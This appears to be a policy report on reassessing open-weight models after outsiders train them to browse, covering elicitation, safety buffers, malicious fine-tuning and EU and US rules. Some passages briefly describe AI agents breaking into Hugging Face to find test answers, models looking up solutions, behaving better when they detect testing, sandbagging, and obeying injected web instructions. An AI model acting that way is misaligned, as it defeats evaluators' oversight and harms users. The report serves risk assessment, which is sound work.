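Alibaba could not have measured this potential with BrowseComp when it released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, because OpenAI did not publish the test until April 2025. Better models for generating training transcripts also became available after the release. Li and colleagues used open-weight reasoning models from 2025, such as QwQ-32B, and MiroMind used several models, including gpt-oss, which came out 11 months after Qwen2.5-72B.

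The software around the model also improved. WebSailor could make at most 30 tool calls per question, while MiroThinker could make up to 600. To leave room for such a long search, MiroThinker's software kept only the most recent search results and pages, along with the model's own reasoning and commands. The two agents differed in training data, methods and software, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the 35-point rise.

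Web access alone probably contributed little. Li and colleagues did not report a score for the original 72-billion-parameter model with a browser, but its 32-billion-parameter relative scored 0.6% without the web and 0.1% with Search-o1, software that lets a model search while it reasons. After WebSailor's training, the smaller model scored 10.5%.

BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure facts, so the nearly 80-fold rise in Qwen2.5-72B's score, to 47.1%, doesn't mean an equal rise in danger. But the earlier biology tests suggest that web access matters most for tasks that require a thorough search of many sources, which is the kind of skill that improved here. A 2024 risk assessment that assumed the model could not do such searches would have been out of date by late 2025.

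### How much a small budget can add

Even a small amount of computing can make an unchanged model better at hacking. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested this on a coding model from the Qwen2.5 family in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. Their hypothetical attacker had eight hours on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, and no help from a stronger model or outside expert.

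An attacker could give the model more attempts or more steps per attempt. The model could also revise its own instructions after a failure, learn from its successful attempts, or redesign the software that runs it. Most of these methods leave its weights unchanged.

The main test was 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The best method for improving it was to let the model revise its instructions and try again. Within the budget, this raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, which would bring it to at least 81%, or about 29 challenges instead of 21.

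In that comparison, the original agent had one attempt and the improved agent had repeated attempts, so some of the gain comes from trying more often. Repeated attempts are easier on a private copy of the target than on a live system, so Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately.

Wei and colleagues argue that an assessment of hacking risk should include the improvements attackers can make to a model, not just the model as its developer released it. Their experiment compared budgets and methods but did not follow a model over time, so the case for reassessing a model later also depends on attackers' options continuing to grow. For example, they did not give their agent web browsing or train it by reinforcement learning, and they say a real attacker could add either.

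### When an old model matters less

Newer models can make an old one less important even if the old one has improved. Suppose $R_t$ is the absolute risk at time $t$ from all the models that people can use. The marginal risk of one model, $m$, is the difference that its availability makes:

$$\Delta_m(t) = R_t(\text{all available models}) - R_t(\text{all available models except } m)$$

If an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards is just as easy to get, removing $m$ changes little, so the marginal risk of $m$ is close to zero. MiniMax-M2, another open-weight model, was only 2 points behind MiroMind's 72-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp when MiroMind published the agent. By July 2026, Qwen-UI-Agent scored 17 points higher than MiroMind's agent with less than 40% of the parameters. Someone who wanted a capable search agent would have had little reason to choose Qwen2.5-72B,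 the model MiroMind had fine-tuned.

Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for its earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little about the model once people had downloaded it. The small risk that gpt-oss added in 2025 has probably shrunk since, because attackers can now choose stronger open-weight models.

However, nobody can recall an open-weight model if its developer has underestimated the danger, which could equally be a reason to give absolute risk more weight. A comparison with other models is also less useful if the developer has underestimated the danger of all of them.

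Better defences can reduce the risk from both old and new models. For example, a website that limits login attempts makes it harder for any agent to guess passwords. A hosted model can also get better safeguards. But an old copy of an open-weight model may become riskier for the person running it, because attackers develop new prompt injections while the model's ability to resist them stays the same.

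Improvements to a model also tend to level off. When Wei and colleagues gave their agent more attempts, each extra attempt helped less than the one before. They cite earlier research that describes this pattern with a formula, which can be written as:

$$S(k) \approx e^{-a k^{-b}}$$

Here $S(k)$ is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. For example, a hypothetical agent that solves 58% of tasks on its first attempt and has a $b$ of 0.5 would solve about 76% within 4 attempts, 87% within 16 and 93% within 64. Each fourfold increase adds four times as many attempts as the last but solves fewer additional tasks.

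Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss did not score higher in biology when they had it answer each question more times and took the most common answer. They had not expected further training to change its general abilities dramatically, because OpenAI had already given the model extensive reinforcement learning before release.

But when one method reaches its limit, another can still improve the model. Qwen2.5-72B gained about 11 points from WebSailor and another 35 from MiroThinker, which came out more than a year after the model's release.

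### Many small additions

A series of releases can raise absolute risk substantially even if each one adds little. Suppose ten developers release open-weight models one after another, each 3% more capable at some dangerous task than the best model before it. The tenth model would be $1.03^{10} \approx 1.34$ times as capable as the best model that existed before the first release. Each developer could truthfully call its own addition small because it compares its model only with the latest one, so no developer's comparison would show the full 34% increase.

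Something similar has happened with search. MiroMind's 72-billion-parameter agent beat the next-best open-weight model by 2 points, a small addition by this measure. Yet the best open-weight score on BrowseComp rose from WebSailor's 12.0% in July 2025 to Kimi K3's 91.2% in 2026. Some of the steps in between were large, but comparing only neighbouring models would still miss most of the total change.

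Risk also depends on how many people can run a model. Qwen-UI-Agent has 27 billion parameters, so it needs much less memory than the 72-billion-parameter agents from 2025. A smaller model could increase absolute risk even if it scored no higher than those agents, because more people could afford to run it. More releases also give attackers more models to choose from, including some with weaker refusals.

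Adding up the risk of every release would overstate the total, though, because a new model often replaces an older one, and an attacker who switches models would be counted twice. Absolute risk depends on what the best available models can do, how many people would misuse them and how well potential targets defend themselves. If defences improve faster than models do, absolute risk could fall even as new models appear.

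A developer can detect a gradual increase in danger by also comparing its model with a fixed threshold, as Wallace and colleagues did with OpenAI's High threshold. Small increases will eventually add up to cross it.

Marginal risk can also rise again. If companies withdraw their hosted models or protect them better, an old open-weight model may become more attractive to an attacker. Other open-weight models are less likely to disappear, because people can keep and share copies. Releasing an open-weight model therefore also raises the baseline against which later developers will measure the risk their own models add, and the developer can't lower that baseline by withdrawing the model.

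## How can a test before release allow for web training that comes later?

A test before release measures what a model can do with the methods that the testers used. Someone may later train the model to browse with better methods, so Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measured capability as a lower bound. Developers can allow for later gains by testing with the best enhancements available, by training the model as an attacker would, and by leaving a safety buffer between the measured capability and the level they consider dangerous. A buffer alone gives weak protection, because the score of a model without web training may be almost no help in predicting how much that training can add.

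The argument can be written as an inequality. Let $s(m,e)$ be the score of model $m$ with enhancement $e$, let $E_0$ be the enhancements that the testers tried, and let $E_t$ be all those that people can use at a later time $t$:

$$\max_{e \in E_0} s(m,e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E_t} s(m,e)$$

The right-hand side can keep growing after release. For Qwen2.5-72B on BrowseComp, it rose from almost zero to 47% in 14 months. The inequality assumes that the scores reflect real ability. If a model finds the test's answers online, its score may be higher than its true ability, so it no longer gives a lower bound.

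### Testing with the best available enhancements

METR (2024), a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, published guidelines for getting a model's best performance before judging it. Under these guidelines, testers first give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. They then improve the model on practice tasks, measure it on separate ones, and read the record of each failure to see how easily someone could fix the problem.

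Some failures have little to do with ability, such as a refusal, a software crash, or a model wrongly claiming it can't use the internet. METR advises testers to fix these or count the attempt as a success, because a small amount of training would remove them. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, still count as failures if the testers have tried to train them away and failed.

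Browsing problems often fall between these two groups, because a fix for one task can cause trouble in another. METR's examples include a browsing tool that can't display a certain site and a model that guesses instead of looking something up. QwQ-32B had the second problem and averaged only 1.5 tool calls per question until researchers trained it. Testers following these guidelines would have tried to correct that on practice tasks before recording a score.

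METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) calls a month of failed attempts to improve a model "moderately good evidence" that others won't achieve huge gains without a large effort. But the testers may have missed a simple trick, or later progress may make such gains easy. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. This is a particular concern for web agents, since reinforcement learning can find ways of searching that nobody demonstrated.

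### Training the model as an attacker would

In malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, the developer decides what skills, data and money an attacker might have, then gives its own team the same resources.

The usual test of an open-weight model measures how often the released version refuses. Wallace and colleagues argued that this tests the wrong model, because attackers can change the released version. They trained the model with the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. An attacker with a weaker system would probably achieve less with the same data and budget. To avoid helping attackers, they published only an outline of the method and kept the trained weights private.

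The result is still an estimate for one kind of attacker at one time. Casper and colleagues list other ways to alter a model, including merging it with another model, removing some of its weights, or storing the weights at lower precision. The outcome of fine-tuning also depends on the training settings and data, and nobody can test every combination. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without common standards, developers may have an incentive to pass such tests with superficial safeguards.

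### A worked safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues' example of a buffer comes from the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023. Anthropic planned to test whether a model could carry out early steps towards copying itself and surviving without human help. The model would be given a command line with internet access and tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected someone could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half the tasks would meet the threshold for stricter safeguards.

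Anthropic listed five example tasks, so a model would have to pass three. It could do that with 3 successes in 50 attempts, or 6% overall. If the real danger began when a model succeeded in half of its attempts at every task (25 in 50), the buffer would cover roughly an eightfold rise in the success rate.

Chance also matters with so few attempts. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance $q$ of passing one task and its chance $P$ of meeting the threshold are:

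$$q = 1-(1-p)^{10}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

The table gives the results for a model that is equally good at all five tasks.

| Success per attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The first row uses Qwen2.5-72B's original score on BrowseComp, which is a different kind of test, but the example shows how a buffer can fail. A model that starts at 0.6% would almost never trigger the safeguards, yet web training could take it close to the 50% danger level. If the testers gave the model some web training first, its starting score would be more informative.

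METR's protocol uses the average success rate instead of counting one success in ten tries as a pass. Whether a model succeeds at least once depends heavily on luck, and a model that manages each routine step only 10% of the time has little chance of completing dozens of steps in a row. A single success matters more for tasks where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

Anthropic also set a buffer in training compute. It aimed for its tests to trigger when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous, and it planned to test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model could fall just short of the trigger and then gain fourfold effective compute before the next test, leaving a margin of only $6/4 = 1.5$ times. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they studied improved performance by as much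 as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, though usually on a narrow set of tasks. Anthropic partly allowed for this by planning to test with nearly the best methods it knew and to repeat the tests every three months, so the buffer mainly had to cover improvements it had not yet found.

*Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance and company policies by the policy think tank IAPS, criticised the pass-rate rule because a pass rate is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Anthropic later moved away from fixed pass rates. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, relies on detailed arguments that a model is safe and on regular risk reports. Anthropic says it can't yet specify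 in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This approach lets the company consider new kinds of web training, but outsiders can't check a judgement as easily as a count of successes.

### How large a margin METR's results suggest

METR (2024) measured how much post-training enhancements improved GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, the pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's June 2023 version, which had gone through instruction tuning and other training, completed 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools (including a browser) and a reward model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

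The right margin therefore depends on which version of the model the testers measured. These figures suggest allowing about 25 percentage points for a model that has only been pre-trained and about 8 for one that has already been trained well as an agent. In the worked example above, even the larger gain would only take a model from 6% to 31%, which is still within the buffer.

METR did not recommend either figure as a general margin, and expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered no reinforcement learning, and it did not try training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. But METR spent only a day or two improving the prompts for the pretrained model, so the 25-point gain may be too high. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so poor software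 can also make a test underestimate what a model can do.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested whether newer models would score higher with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding scaffolds than with METR's own general-purpose ones, which METR had not optimised for any particular family of models. The score was a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant, and giving Opus four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

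METR's result supports a small margin for scaffold changes when a model already works well as an agent, but not for further training, because METR left the weights unchanged. The tasks also focused on software, so the result may not apply to long web searches.

METR's 2024 protocol does give one very conservative limit for risks from autonomous models. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. Adding up the model's average success rate at each level gives $L$, which METR converts into a horizon $H$ in hours:

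$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

A model that does every task of up to an hour and nothing longer has $L = 3$ and a horizon of 64 minutes. METR thought that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer scaled it up fourfold. Later training that adds 0.5 to $L$ doubles the horizon, so it would bring a model at 30 minutes to the one-hour limit.

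That limit is of little use for clearing recent leading models. Using its later definition of time horizon, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A buffer for such a model has to cover this measurement error as well as future training. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even its expanded set of tasks was nearly too easy for the best models, which makes further gains harder to measure.

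### Why tests with the web switched on are hard to run

A model with web access may look up the answers to its test. OpenAI's Deep Research did this on hacking challenges, and the gpt-oss testers blocked sites where they found published solutions. But a blocklist covers only the copies of the solutions the testers know about, and it may block information that a real attacker could use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers even though OpenAI had given them no direct internet access.

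A model with web access can find a task online during the test, even if the task was kept out of its training data. METR therefore tried to write tasks with no solutions on the public web. It also advises testers to look for specific evidence, such as long passages copied from an existing solution, before rejecting a high score. For its 2026 scaffold tests, METR had a language model scan every run for cheating and then checked the suspicious ones by hand. Testers can also report scores with and without the runs in which the model found a solution, as OpenAI did for Deep Research.

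Questions about recent events, like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, are harder for a model to answer from memory. But the events don't stay recent, and someone may post the answers once the questions are public.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR reports that AI systems typically do, and that they behave better as a result. An imitation shop or email service could reveal the test, so an agent might refuse a harmful task there that it would carry out on a real site. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing worse. Models don't always recognise a test, though. GPT-5 running in Codex often ended its automated tests by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. METR is considering more realistic simulations and ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested.

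Live websites also make it hard to repeat a test. A page may change between runs, a free service may close, or a site may detect automated visits and block the agent. METR found that results can vary a lot even when the agent and the task are identical. Testing on saved pages removes some of this variation, but it doesn't measure how well the model works on the current web. A tester could compare versions of a model on saved pages and run a smaller live test to check whether the results also hold on live sites.

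### What to measure besides the final answer

A web agent can cause harm before it writes its answer, or while it refuses the request in writing, so testers need a record of the whole run.

| What to record | What the final answer may hide |
|---|---|
| Every search query | The model declined the request but searched for harmful material |
| Every page opened | The model found the test's answer, or read a page that weakened its refusal |
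| Every action and its effect on the site | The model apologised and then carried out the task |
| The step at which the model refused | The model had already done part of the harm |

Testers should give the same harmful requests to the original model, with and without web tools, and to a version fine-tuned to use the web. They should also give each model ordinary tasks, since a model may complete fewer harmful tasks because it can't operate the websites. They can include pages with injected instructions in the same comparison.

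Small differences in refusal rates mean little without enough requests and repeated runs. If two versions refuse proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ requests each, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 requests per test and refusal rates near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two refusal rates is 5.7 percentage points, so a difference of up to about 11 points could be due to chance. With 440 requests per test, the number Fraser and colleagues used, chance could explain a difference of up to about 5 points.

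Testing with more requests doesn't remove the variation between training runs, so a developer also needs to train and test several copies. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies for each combination of model and data. They also tested one version repeatedly and found that scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before it.

### Cost and false alarms

Worst-case training is expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Few developers have a reinforcement-learning system like OpenAI's. METR designed its protocol to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. Ten such evaluations a year would cost up to $20 million, and METR acknowledged that spending much more than that could strain the smallest frontier developers.

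Smaller developers can still test for cheaper attacks. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer could also train its model to imitate a few thousand browsing transcripts from a stronger model, as Deng and colleagues did. These tests would cover changes that far more people can afford to make, though they would not show what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

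A wide buffer can also delay or block harmless releases. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a model that succeeded in only 5% of its attempts would have had a 32% chance of triggering stricter safeguards. METR suggests that developers often respond by pausing to run better tests before paying for safeguards that may be unnecessary. But it warns that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants, and recommends that independent experts examine them.

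Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it can monitor how people use its model and stop dangerous enhancements. This makes a smaller buffer easier to defend for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model can correct too large a buffer by running more tests and releasing the model later, but it can't take back a model it released with too small a buffer.

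## Who must check again when a model gains web access?

Often, nobody has to check again. The largest developers have promised to reassess their own models after significant changes, and laws in the EU and California now make parts of that promise mandatory. But these laws almost never require a new assessment when an outsider trains an open-weight model to use the web. Under them, responsibility depends largely on how much computing the training used, and training a model to use the web takes very little.

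### What the developers have promised

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had a trigger for testing that suited web training well. Anthropic would comprehensively test a model, whether new or existing, once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better scaffolds, had accumulated. It used calendar time because it had no good measure of how much the improvements added, and it hoped to finish each round of tests within about a month.

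The version in force since July 2026 has no such trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If Anthropic gave an existing model a browser, the next Risk Report should cover the result, but that report could come out months after the launch. Anthropic's own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it.

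OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features. Web access could easily count as a significant new feature. OpenAI must test the model before such a change goes live, but only if the change makes the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards out of date and could plausibly take the model past a danger threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

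The framework also has an exception that could let web training go unchecked. If a model was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI therefore looks for a large increase only if someone already suspects one. Qwen2.5-72B's original score on BrowseComp would have given little reason to suspect one.

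These triggers may have changed since. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that level for Astra.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes that this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To find out, the company checks versions of the model after each post-training run, using general benchmarks and sometimes a lighter set of danger tests. Training a model to browse would therefore lead to at least a quick check before release. Connecting an unchanged model to a browser might not, because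 the company compares versions of the model. It partly makes up for this by trying to test each model with the kind of software people are likely to build around it.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a change is large enough to matter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, criticises Google DeepMind's policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The policies also bind only the companies that wrote them, so an outsider who downloads gpt-oss and trains it to operate websites has not promised OpenAI that they will test it.

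### What EU law requires of the original developer

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

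The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

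Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), whose signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further post-training and access to additional tools, so fine-tuning a model or giving it a browser can trigger an update. If the provider makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the Code also calls for lighter tests at suitable points along the way.

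OpenAI applies this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It will update its report if further post-training materially changes what a model can do, or if the model's use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases the risk. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code.

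According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission considers a model to be the same model however much its own provider trains it after release. The provider therefore updates its existing assessment rather than starting again as if the model were new.

### One third of the original compute

The European Commission treats an outsider who modifies a company's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act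 unpacked 27*.

WebGPT shows how far web training can fall below this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of the original model's training compute is about $10^{23}$ operations. WebGPT's fine-tuning on human demonstrations used roughly 0.01% of the original compute, or $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. An outsider could have repeated that fine-tuning more than 3,000 times before reaching the one-third threshold and becoming a provider.

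The Commission set a high threshold so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. A company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, unless the model poses systemic risk. The original provider keeps its duties, and the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may need to comply.

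Compute is a poor measure of what web training adds. Web training greatly raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on BrowseComp, whereas a developer could use far more compute on extra pre-training and change the model much less. The threshold is only an indication of a significant change, and the guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect also counts. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a small company has little reason to expect such a ruling.

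### California, New York and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks in the report.

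The Act doesn't define a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a change is substantial, so each company largely sets its own threshold. Google DeepMind's two-part test is one example. It's unclear whether adding a browser to a model without changing its weights would count.

The Act also covers only very large harms. OpenAI's framework gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a web agent obeys hidden instructions and empties one user's bank account, the harm is far below this threshold, so the developer could comply with the Act without testing for such attacks.

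As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including on modified models, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Both laws resemble company policies, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

The federal government has no comparable statute. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but the government can take a model off the market by other means. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the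 government's request.

It is unclear whether a model that the government has already reviewed would need another review when it gains web access, or how soon.

### A small company publishes a web agent

Suppose a company with ten employees downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes the model on 3,000 recordings of a stronger model using websites. The recordings average 50,000 tokens each, and the company trains on the full set three times. It then publishes the new weights for anyone in the EU or the United States to download.

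The original training took about $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the model is general-purpose under EU law but isn't presumed to pose systemic risk. The number of parameters is the same in both rounds of training, so the company's share of the original compute is simply the ratio of the tokens:

$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 3}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0045\%$$

To become a provider, the company would have to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens instead of 450 million. Even if it added a round of reinforcement learning that used 100 times as much compute as the fine-tuning, its total would be less than 0.5% of the compute used to train the original model.

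| Rule | What the small company must do | What the original developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety policies | Nothing, unless it has adopted one | Whatever it promised for its own releases |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Nothing, as it is far below one third | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, plus documentation if its licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption |
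| California's SB 53 | Nothing, as it hasn't used $10^{26}$ operations | Nothing, for the same reason |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing, for the same reason |
| US executive order | No known duty | No known duty |

Under these rules, nobody has to check whether the new agent still refuses harmful requests or whether it obeys instructions hidden in web pages, so the company could publish it immediately.

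If the original model were larger, its developer would have more duties, but the small company's duties would hardly change. If the original training had taken more than $10^{25}$ operations, the developer would have had to assess systemic risks before releasing the weights, and to reassess them if it learned that web agents built on the model had undermined the first assessment. Above $10^{26}$ operations, California's law would also apply to the developer. The small company would still be exempt, because the law covers only developers that have used that much compute themselves.

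The Code would require the original developer to consider the effect on risk before adding the same skill to a systemic-risk model it hosts. So two organisations could make the same change to the same weights, and only one would have to check the result.

Other laws still apply to the small company. The Commission's guidelines don't affect liability, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable under the directive as if it were the manufacturer, although free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. This gives a company that sells its agent a reason to test it, but the directive doesn't set a test or a deadline. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses could also require checks on the finished system, for example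 if a customer used the agent to sort job applications.

### Who should have to check

The original developer is best placed to do the expensive tests because it has the computing power and the specialists, and only it can decide not to release the weights. OpenAI's framework calls for fine-tuning a model during testing if the company intends to publish the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. Anthropic went further in its 2025 policy and doubted that a model with dangerous abilities could pass the company's tests against misuse once its weights were public, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

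But a developer can't foresee every later modification or watch what people do with their copies. SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would still have made developers responsible for some modified copies. Their duty to take reasonable care would have covered copies of their largest models that others had combined with new software, such as a browser, or fine-tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the fine-tuning exceeded that limit and cost more than $10 million, the modifier would have become responsible. The computing limit was 30% of the bill's threshold for the original model, close to the share the EU later chose.

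Critics thought this was unfair to developers and would discourage them from releasing open-weight models. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker can't prevent a buyer from putting it in a bomb. The comparison is weaker for dangers a developer can test for. Fine-tuning for web access is one of the most predictable changes people will make to a capable open-weight model, so a developer can reasonably include it in the tests before release.

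The modifier knows things the original developer can't, such as which data it used, which tools it added and what it expects customers to do with the agent. It can also compare the model before and after training. The refusal tests described earlier used between a few dozen and a few hundred requests. Even a small company can afford that, but not an assessment of whether the agent could help someone build a biological weapon. A sensible duty for modifiers would therefore cover refusals and prompt injection, and leave the most severe risks to the original developer and public bodies. This duty wouldn't stop anyone who removes a model's refusals on purpose or publishes it anonymously.

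Hosts could enforce a duty to check again. A site that distributes models could ask for test results with each upload and take down agents that fail badly. But it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. A company that runs the agent for its customers has much more control.

It makes little sense to hold users responsible for testing, because most can't tell whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe, and with prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Users do decide what to ask for and which accounts to connect, and the law already punishes those who commit fraud or break into computers.

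Some critics of these laws would regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. The same web agent can book a train or run a scam, and regulators can't tell which from its training compute. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly objected that the bill focused on the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Rules on use would also apply equally to a fine-tuned model and an unmodified one with a browser, so regulators wouldn't have to decide how much modification requires a new check.

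A rule on use works well when the harm is limited and someone can find the person responsible. For example, an employer that uses an agent to reject job applicants unlawfully can be identified. The rule works less well when the harm is irreversible, when the user is anonymous, or when an agent does something nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In those cases the rule takes effect only after the damage, which a test before release might have prevented.

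Anthropic's current policy instead proposes that independent bodies decide which developers must analyse their models' risks and whether the analysis is good enough. This would spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A judgement about what a change adds could replace a fixed compute threshold, but the independent body would first have to learn that a small company had published a new web agent.
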